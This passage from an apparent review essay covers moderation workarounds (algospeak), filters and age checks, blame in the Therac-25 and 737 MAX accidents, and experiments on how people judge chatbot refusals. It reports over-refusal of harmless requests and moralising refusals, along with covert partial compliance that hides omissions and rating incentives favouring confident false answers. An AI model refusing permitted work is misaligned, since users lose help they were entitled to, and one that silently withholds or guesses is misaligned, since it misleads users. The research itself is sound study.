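TikTok users call such coded language "algospeak", and many use it for harmless subjects. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 creators who used it, for example by writing "lebean" for "lesbian". The creators thought that TikTok's moderation was random and inaccurate and ignored context. They tried to predict how the algorithm would classify a video while making sure that the intended audience could still find it. Like the nurses who copied barcodes, they used the workaround to get ordinary work done. But Steen and colleagues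 could not check which words TikTok actually restricted, so some of the caution may have been unnecessary.

Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that platforms soon learn to catch a new spelling, so people move on to other codes, images or gestures. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same cycle a decade after the Instagram research, and adds that pictures and sound now carry much of the meaning. Filters that read only text miss these signals. Each round can also create new false alarms. If a community adopts an ordinary word as a code and the platform bans it, the filter also catches everyone who uses the word in its usual sense.

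### Filters and age checks for children

Parents who install a filter at home mainly want to keep their children from seeing something upsetting, and may accept a good deal of overblocking in return. Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, asked parents in Europe about their use of filters and their children about what they had seen online. The link between filter use and what the children had seen was inconsistent and too small to matter in practice.

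This was not an experiment, and some parents may have installed a filter because their child had already come across the kind of content it blocks. That would make filters look less effective than they are. Children also go online with phones, friends' devices and other people's wifi, so a filter could work perfectly on the family computer and still make little difference to what a child sees in a month.

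Several American states require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in those states with an estimate of how many there would have been without the laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half. But searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by nearly half, and searches for virtual private networks, which can make a computer appear to be somewhere else, rose by about a quarter.

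Search data don't show anyone's age. Many of the people who switched sites were presumably adults who didn't want to hand over identification. The laws might still have stopped some children, especially younger ones who weren't looking very hard. But the searches suggest that a check on some sites sends part of their traffic to sites without one, which may also be less careful in other respects.

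### Who answers a survey about removals

*Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender, West and colleagues, 2016) relied on people who came forward to report that a platform had taken something down. Like other individual complaints, such reports can't show how common a problem is, because people with a grievance are probably the most likely to describe their experience. Someone who wasn't bothered and just reposted had little reason to get in touch.

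Jhaver and colleagues did better by inviting a random sample of people with removed posts, but only 8.2% submitted the survey. In that survey, 60% of respondents called the removal unfair. If people who thought so were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, at about 15% against 5%, they would make up only a third of all the people invited. The true figure could also be higher, since some of the angriest users may have left Reddit without reading the message. The 379 respondents who had not noticed the removal learned of it from the invitation, which also gave them a way to complain about it.

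## Accident reports and experiments on who gets blamed

After a fatal accident involving a safeguard, investigators, newspapers and sometimes courts decide how much to blame the person at the controls. Their decisions also affect later users, because someone who expects blame for overriding software has a reason to obey it even when they think it is wrong.

### The Therac-25 and the proceed key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

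The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL, the Canadian manufacturer, left most of this work to software in the Therac-25. The two machines shared a programming error, so comparing them shows what the interlocks did. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing the fuses of a Therac-20, and the physicist there traced the problem to the same error that had killed two patients in Tyler, Texas.

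The first Tyler accident, in March 1986, began when the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up and corrected it, but the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction finished within that time. The screen therefore showed the electron treatment she wanted, while the machine kept beam settings meant for X-rays, which need a current about 100 times as strong. In effect, the software silently substituted other settings for the ones she chose, although nobody had designed it to.

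The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the code. A sheet on the side of the machine listed it as a "dose input 2" error. A technician later testified that this could mean the dose was too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

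The pause was a soft stop that an operator could dismiss with one key up to five times before the software required a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 pauses for low dose rates on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the pauses, which is an example of alert fatigue. Her training had also given her a reason to think they were harmless, because her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

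Forcing a full reset after a fault would have prevented only some of the harm. Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to require one after dose-rate faults, following a 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, but AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. In later simulations of the first Tyler accident, the possible dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. A reset would have spared the patient the second burst, but only something like the old interlocks could have prevented the first.

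At first, hospital staff and AECL mostly did not blame the operators for the accidents, because they denied that an overdose had happened. When a patient in Georgia said the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused another patient's injury. Staff there X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into use. Four days later, the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

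The operator helped find the cause. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated it until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. AECL then wrote to clinics, telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards.

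Leveson and Turner argue that "human error" explains very little, because almost every cause of an accident, including bad design and poor maintenance, is a human error. They consider "software error" nearly as unhelpful. The causes they list include the missing interlocks, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's lack of a procedure for following up injury reports.

### Nose-down commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

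A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but they drew heavily on Boeing's internal documents.

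Both aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The alert for disagreement between the plane's two angle sensors did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. The pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, but they also faced several other warnings at once, including ones about airspeed and altitude.

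The easier way for the pilots to override MCAS was to use the electric trim switches, which could stop and reverse each push, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to work out quickly which of their many problems mattered most, then flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric power.

A central dispute was how quickly crews could respond correctly to a malfunction. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed they would do so within three seconds. The House committee cites federal guidance that assumes four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

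The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same plane. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. So pilots could solve the problem, but it took someone who was not busy flying the plane. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, and the next crew fought more than 20 nose-down commands before they crashed.

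Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and the cutout switches but did not name MCAS. Knowing about the switches might not have been enough. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019), the Ethiopian Airlines crew used them but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The electric trim was working again shortly before the final nose-down command.

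The House committee found that Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the Lion Air pilots, and Boeing's bulletin pointed crews to "existing procedures". The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), was more balanced. It listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019) also describes maintenance failures and crew mistakes. According to an extract published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew did not manage the alerts effectively, partly because the situation was difficult and partly because of weaknesses that had already appeared in training.

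Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots would pull back anyway when the nose drops, so they can now override MCAS without first diagnosing the fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

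One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water, overriding a safeguard that was working correctly. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generators, and the available readings suggested there was too much. Less than two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

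Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. American news coverage still focused on the pilots' confusion.

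In 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features were disabled while that software was driving. But video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

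Elish treats the Therac-25 as a counterexample, since newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had found the software error, and the operators could not know about the overdoses unless patients complained. But Leveson and Turner's history shows that for ten months after the first overdose, neither the operators nor the software was blamed. AECL accepted that a patient had been hurt in Hamilton but suspected a faulty switch, and after the other accidents it said that the machine could not have caused an overdose. This wrong diagnosis and the repeated denials kept blame away from the software as effectively as blaming an operator could have.

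The 737 MAX fits Elish's account at first. The first crash was sudden and public, the software responded to a high sensor reading as its designers had intended, and the pilots knew something was wrong. But the pilots did not carry most of the blame for long. A second crash within five months, at a different airline, probably made it much harder to explain the first as one crew's mistake.

One weakness of the idea is that it does not specify how much blame an operator deserves. The Lion Air crew had limited control, but the Indonesian investigators still thought the crew had made mistakes. Elish also chose famous accidents, which cannot show how often people blame operators unfairly. Experiments can help because researchers can change who made the mistake while keeping the rest of the story the same.

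### Splitting the blame between a person and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some versions a human drove and a machine could take over, and in others the roles were reversed.

The researchers compared two kinds of failure. In a wrongful intervention, the main driver was driving correctly until the backup took over and caused the crash. In a missed intervention, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it. People blamed the backup more than the main driver after a wrongful intervention, where only the backup had made a mistake, whether the backup was a human or a machine. They blamed the machine less after a missed intervention, where both had made a mistake.

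People blame the software when it overrules a competent driver and kills someone. The crumple zone effect appears when the human has also made a mistake, or when people think so. This may help explain the argument over the 737 MAX. If the pilots did nothing wrong, the crash resembles a wrongful intervention, and the software should get most of the blame. But if they failed to follow a checklist that would have saved them, it becomes a case of shared error. A manufacturer can therefore reduce its share of the blame by pointing to an override that the operator did not use, even if few people could have used it in time.

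However, the participants read short descriptions and knew exactly who had made each mistake. After a real crash, the two sides often disagree about who made which mistake.

In less serious situations, people may shift blame from a human to an AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had people hold text conversations that went either well or badly. Some used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that suggested AI-written replies. When the conversation went badly, people who had used the AI app held their human partner less responsible. They seemed to think the AI had pushed their partner into saying the wrong thing.

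This result is the reverse of Elish's pattern, despite the borrowed title, because people blamed the AI, which protected the human. The two results are compatible if people blame whoever they think controlled the outcome. A suggested reply can look like pressure on the person sending it, while a backup driver's job is to stop the machine's mistakes. The experiment is also weak evidence about what a jury would do, because an awkward chat is much less serious than a death.

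### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

In two experiments, Americans judged doctors as if serving on a jury. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed each of 2,000 adults one of four stories, in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

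When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice were less likely to be held liable than those who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Safety warnings usually fall into the first case, because they recommend standard care, such as not prescribing two drugs that interact.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. Apart from the missed condition, the stories differed only in what they said about AI.

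| What participants learned about AI | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In these cases, the radiologist faced more legal risk after rejecting a correct AI finding than after using no AI. The share of people who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only 6.3 and 1.7 points lower than with no AI, and neither difference was statistically significant.

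Some of the extra blame may be fair, since a radiologist who ignored a correct warning had more information than one who never received it. But the participants, unlike the radiologist, knew that the warning was correct. They were more lenient in the brain-bleed case when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms.

Neither experiment included lawyers' arguments or discussion among jurors, both of which could change a verdict. Bernstein and colleagues also did not include a case in which a radiologist followed a false alarm and ordered a needless procedure. Measuring how strong the incentive to obey the software is would require comparing the penalties for wrongly following it and wrongly ignoring it.

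### Why people may not use an override

The earlier rule for heeding a stop compared the harm it could prevent with the cost of giving way to a wrong one. A professional also has to consider the personal consequences. Let *R* be the penalty they expect for rejecting a correct warning, and *F* the penalty for following a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the warning is correct, someone who thinks only of their own position will follow it when

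*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose an AI flags a possible tumour, the only way to check is a risky biopsy, and missing a tumour is nine times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy. The radiologist should then order a biopsy if the chance of a tumour is above 10%. But a missed tumour may lead to a lawsuit, while a needless biopsy usually leads to relief and perhaps a complaint. A self-interested radiologist who expects a missed tumour to be 99 times as bad for them as a needless biopsy will order one whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1%.

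When a flag has between a 1% and 10% chance of being correct, the radiologist's best choice for themselves is bad for the patients. The table shows the results for 100 flags that each have a 5% chance of being correct. A needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm to the patient, and a complaint about such a biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm to the radiologist.

| | Follows all 100 flags | Rejects all 100 flags |
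|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 95 needless biopsies | 5 missed tumours |
| Harm to patients | 95 | 45 |
| Cost to the radiologist | 95 | 495 |

Following every flag does about twice as much harm to patients as rejecting them all, but less than a fifth as much harm to the radiologist. Even if radiologists give harm to patients the same weight as harm to themselves, the threshold rises only from 1% to about 1.8% (2 ÷ 110).

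In this situation the software has a soft stop, which the radiologist can officially override. But doing so would mean accepting a personal risk for the patient's benefit, so many radiologists might treat it as a hard stop. A low override rate could then mean that they trust the software or that they fear being sued, and usage records wouldn't distinguish the two.

The same incentive can also lead people to override software. Therac-25 operators had good reason to press "P" to proceed after a pause, because this was standard procedure and they believed an overdose was practically impossible. Resetting the machine after each of 40 pauses a day would have delayed treatment for no apparent benefit. People are probably safest from blame when they do what their colleagues normally do, whether that means obeying the software or overriding it.

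Doctors override most drug alerts, so fear of blame does not control every decision. Many of those alerts concern drugs that the patient has already taken safely, so a doctor who dismisses one is unlikely to face a lawsuit over it. Obeying a warning to avoid blame is more likely when warnings are rare, the software records each override, and a mistake can cause serious, traceable harm. The experiments measured the public's opinions of doctors rather than doctors' behavior, so they do not show how often this happens.

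Hospitals could weaken the incentive by recording how often each kind of warning is wrong and making that figure available in court. The more lenient judgments in the brain-bleed case suggest that jurors would take it into account. Recording what the doctor saw and why they disagreed would also help, because a jury that knows only that the software was right will struggle to imagine a good reason for rejecting its advice.

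## Experiments on how people judge chatbot refusals

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI's finding can reject it, perhaps at some legal risk, but someone whose chatbot refuses a request has to reword it, try another chatbot or give up. Their choice may depend on how the chatbot words its refusal, so researchers have tested different wordings. More recently, they have also compared refusals with the answers people might have received instead, including false ones.

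*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early experiments comparing four styles of denial. One used requests that a chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and the other used requests that its policies ruled out. The chatbot either declined briefly without a reason, gave a factual explanation, gave an opinion about the request, or diverted the person to something else. People found the brief denial significantly more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

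These results suggest that a chatbot should give a reason and offer an alternative when it refuses. But the experiments compared only styles of refusal, so they can't show how far a good style makes up for the missing answer. Later experiments added full and partial answers, varied people's motives for asking, and tested repeated refusals.

### From a flat refusal to a full answer

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States. Each person asked each of four simulated chatbots two questions, for a total of 3,840 pairs of questions and responses. Participants picked topics from a list, and the researchers supplied a question and a motive for asking it. The motives for asking how to make fire without matches, for example, were a camping trip (harmless) and destroying evidence of a crime (malicious).

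GPT-4o wrote the responses in advance, in five forms. A flat refusal only declined. An explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information but left out usable details without mentioning the omission. Full compliance answered the question. Each participant saw four full answers and one response of each other type, and rated each response from 1 to 7 right after reading it. The averages below are sums of the coefficients that Zheng and colleagues report.

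| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. They base this on how far each response fell short of a full answer, with a flat refusal lowering satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41. Frustration fell by only about a third, from 5.15 to 3.41, which means many people were still annoyed.

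The experiment confirms that flat refusals are the least popular kind. Redirection was no more satisfying than an explained refusal and seemed less transparent. Both were much less satisfying than partial compliance.

### Whether the motive matters

The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the chatbot's response, while their motive for asking explained 0.04%. Even people with a malicious motive rated a full answer as more appropriate than a flat refusal (about 5.8 against 4.1).

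The questions looked harmless, and included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", so the results don't show that people want chatbots to help criminals. In the malicious version of the diet question, the person was writing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. Refusing to describe a balanced diet does almost nothing to stop that advertisement, so participants could sensibly prefer an answer whatever the motive. They might judge differently if the answer itself were dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

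Participants were also role-playing. Someone who only imagines wanting to destroy evidence loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well people stayed in role.

Zheng and colleagues also report that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but their coefficients imply the opposite. They add up to an average satisfaction with flat refusals of about 2.4 for malicious motives and 1.7 for harmless ones, while partial compliance scored about 4.1 for both. The discrepancy probably arises because the regression has a separate term for whether the response suited the motive. In this design, the motive and the response already determine that, so no single coefficient has a clear meaning by itself. The totals are more intuitive, since a flat refusal is harder to accept when the person has done nothing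 wrong.

If the totals are right, flat refusals most bother the people whom the chatbot had no reason to refuse, which matters for over-refusal. However, the wording of the response made a much bigger difference than the motive did.

### Vague answers that pass for real ones

People may like partial compliance partly because many of them mistake it for a fairly ordinary answer. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer on the seven-point scale, while they rated a flat refusal 4.18 points below.

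Participants also rated the vague answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons (4.41 against 4.25). This rating can't be a good measure of how open the chatbot was, because the vague answer hid that the chatbot was withholding something. It shows only that participants had no reason to be suspicious.

In this form, partial compliance is close to silent substitution, and the reaction to Claude Fable 5's hidden limits shows how angry some users can become when they learn of such a practice. A useful next experiment would compare the vague answer with and without a sentence saying that the chatbot had left out some details. If most of the advantage remained with the sentence included, designers could keep it without hiding the omission from users.

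The experiment does not show that partial compliance is safe either. The researchers screened every response for harmful content, but there was little to find in answers to questions about diets and jokes. They did not test whether a determined person could piece together dangerous instructions from several general answers. Vagueness may also hurt honest users. Someone who gets a vague answer about network security may think they have learned all there is to know, whereas after a flat refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

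### How chatbots refuse in practice

Zheng and colleagues then tested how nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responded to questions with a harmless motive, a malicious motive or none. The models often changed their approach when given a motive, but they used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal.

Training may be part of the reason. Developers often train a chatbot to produce responses that score well on a reward model, a program that rates possible responses. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any kind of refusal, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. But on questions that looked harmful, two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Because the rankings differed, the way a chatbot refuses could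 depend on which reward model its developer used.

A reward model that gives partial compliance a low score for being evasive might be working as its developers intended, since evasiveness is a fault in most conversations. The mismatch between the model's scores and users' ratings shows that they measure different things, but not which of them a developer should follow.

Newer models refuse differently from older ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models declined in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partially in 4%. Partial compliance meant delivering a recognisable part of what the user asked for, which is a stricter definition than Zheng and colleagues used. In most of the rest, a separate safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply.

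Only 23% of the refusals gave no reason, and three older models accounted for many of those. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The models gave a safer alternative in 39% of refusals and offered to help with something else in 55%. This is progress by the standard of the 2024 experiments, in which people liked bare denials least.

70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, usually that the request was harmful or wrong, and only 6% referred to the company's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Even when a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, the models described the request as wrong about 40% of the time, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

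Li and colleagues suspect that this moralising makes people feel ashamed or provoked, but they analysed the models' responses and did not ask readers how they felt. Reactance theory gives their concern some support. On Reddit, people seemed to take a bot's decisions less personally than a human moderator's, and a chatbot that condemns the person's request may lose that advantage.

### A false answer or no answer

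A chatbot may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. This protects the user from a hallucination, a plausible but false answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people would be grateful for such refusals.

The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw responses to 18 general questions, such as whether lawyers may lie for their clients. The researchers had prepared a true and a false two-sentence answer to every question. One group saw nine true answers, nine false answers and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 responses, and another two groups saw four. In each pair, one group saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer, while the other also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

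Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, reason given | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, reason given | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. They had some idea that the false answers were worse, rating their accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for true ones.

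This does not mean that people knowingly preferred falsehoods. Nobody told them which answers were false, and the average rating of 3.1 is in the middle of the scale. That average could combine high ratings from people who believed a false answer with low ratings from people who recognised the error. To find out whether people prefer an answer they know is wrong, researchers would have to analyse the ratings of those who recognised the error separately, or tell participants about the error and ask them to rate the answer again.

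The question's wording also counts against refusals, because participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer" and a refusal contains no answer. People can be disappointed when a chatbot admits ignorance and still believe that it should. When Nahar and colleagues asked about principles at the end, participants agreed fairly strongly that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.12 out of 5). They were almost exactly neutral on whether they would rather have some answer than none (3.03).

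The gap is a problem for companies that train chatbots on users' ratings. Suppose a chatbot is unsure and its guess has a probability *q* of being right. Using the ratings from the group that saw two explained refusals, the average satisfaction with a guess is

3.77*q* + 2.99(1 − *q*)

Even if the guess is certain to be wrong (*q* = 0), it scores 2.99, compared with 1.91 for an explained refusal. A chatbot trained only to maximise these ratings would therefore never admit that it didn't know. The ratings don't account for people who rely on a false answer and later lose money or end up in a lawsuit, because raters don't yet know about that harm. Developers would need to count it separately.

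### Why refusals did not make the other answers more credible

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot's refusals increase people's trust in the answers it does give. People thought the answers from a system that sometimes refused were no more accurate or confident than those from a system that never refused. Refusals might increase trust if users understood that a chatbot that declines when it is unsure ought to be more reliable when it does answer.

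The participants were right not to place more trust in the system's other answers just because it had refused some questions. Half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the system refused. The researchers had also rotated the refusals among the questions, so the system was no more likely to refuse a hard question than an easy one.

A fairer test would use a system that refuses questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it would get nine of the 18 questions right by answering them all, refusing four of the others would make nine of its 14 answers true (64% instead of 50%). People might still not notice, since they were only moderately good at telling true answers from false ones and would see just 14. They might need weeks of use, or to be told how often the system's answers are right, before their trust matched its accuracy.

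The same feature of the design may have made the refusals look worse than they deserve. One question was whether people should wash chicken before cooking it. An AI that says it can't find enough information to answer that seems incompetent, and it is over-refusing, because the question is answerable. People might be more patient with a system that declined to predict next year's share prices.

Refusals did little to lower people's overall opinion of the system. A combined score for warmth, competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and intention to use the system again was only 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale when it never refused. The plausible range (−0.10 to 0.28) rules out a large average penalty, at least in a session that typically lasted about 17 minutes. The penalty was larger among people who dislike uncertainty. Those one standard deviation above average on this trait rated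 the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

### When an explanation helps

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Without a reason, people disliked each refusal about equally whether there were two or four.

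Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. That is plausible, and it resembles the hospital findings, in which clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit grew. But the experiment changed how often people read each reason along with the number of refusals. It used only two reasons, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once, and people who saw four read each twice. A reason may have looked like a stock phrase the second time. A chatbot that gave a specific reason for each refusal might keep more of the benefit of explaining, but the experiment did not test this.

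Even the highest rating for refusals, 1.91, was more than a point below the rating for a false answer. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. Replacing one true and one false answer with two refusals would lower the average by about that much, so the refusals don't seem to have made people less satisfied with the rest of the conversation.

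The effect may not carry over to safety refusals. Telling someone that their request could help a criminal implies that they might be one, whereas telling them that the evidence conflicts implies nothing about them and may even be useful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on safety refusals, an explained refusal scored 0.77 points higher on satisfaction than a flat one on the seven-point scale, so explanations can help there too. However, each participant saw only one explained refusal, so the experiment did not test how people react after several. Research on removed posts also suggests that people would rather be given a reason than be lectured.

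### Refusals of people's own requests

In both experiments, people judged answers to questions someone else had written. A person who doesn't need to know whether lawyers can lie, for example, has little reason to check the answer or to mind much if the chatbot refuses to give one. The ratings may therefore understate how frustrating refusals are and how harmful false answers can be.

*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in conditions closer to real use. The researchers asked 22 creative writers to bring work in progress and three requests of the kind they would normally make, such as turning ideas into an outline or finishing a story. A chatbot then refused all three, in several styles and tones, although the requests were harmless. The researchers wanted to know whether a refusal could prompt writers to think about how much they relied on AI.

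The writers mostly agreed that a refusal should give a reason and suggest an alternative, which fits the 2024 findings. They disagreed about which reasons were acceptable. Some thought a chatbot that called their request inappropriate was "scolding" them, which they felt was out of place in a tool. Others, who wanted the chatbot to behave more like a collaborator, found the same kind of explanation "caring" because it seemed to come from concern for the craft of writing. Many of this second group objected to personal criticism, such as being called lazy, but a few writers said a confrontational refusal would make them want to prove the chatbot wrong.

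These differences suggest that average ratings hide disagreement among readers. A moral explanation with a middling score may please half its readers and offend the other half, in which case no single wording will suit everyone. Timing also mattered. One writer thought a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are still unclear, could make people give up. Another objected to refusals later on, when they already knew what they wanted and the chatbot was only getting in the way.

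The study included 22 writers, enough to show that such reactions exist but not how common they are. The writers knew they were there to discuss refusals, and the chatbot had carried out the same three requests at the start of the study. Because they had already seen its answers, they may have found it easier to accept a refusal calmly. They may also have found some of its reasons unconvincing, since it claimed to be unable to do what it had just done.

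Qin and colleagues counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to reflect on it instead of wanting to get round it, for example by switching to another AI. This measures what people intend to do, and their choices between competing chatbots are better evidence of what they will put up with. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used such choices, which people made on their own prompts, to estimate how refusals affect which model they prefer.

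## Chatbot refusals and filters in everyday use

The best-known record of people choosing between chatbots comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two language models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The votes therefore show how people judge a refusal against another model's answer to a request they thought of themselves.

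### Votes against refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, excluding conversations longer than one exchange. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest, with 88% accuracy on responses it had not seen. Responses labelled ethical refusals cited safety, the law or propriety. Technical refusals cited something the model lacked, such as access to today's gold price. In disclaimers, the model mentioned one of these problems but tried to answer anyway.

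| Response | Contests won, any opponent | Contests won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

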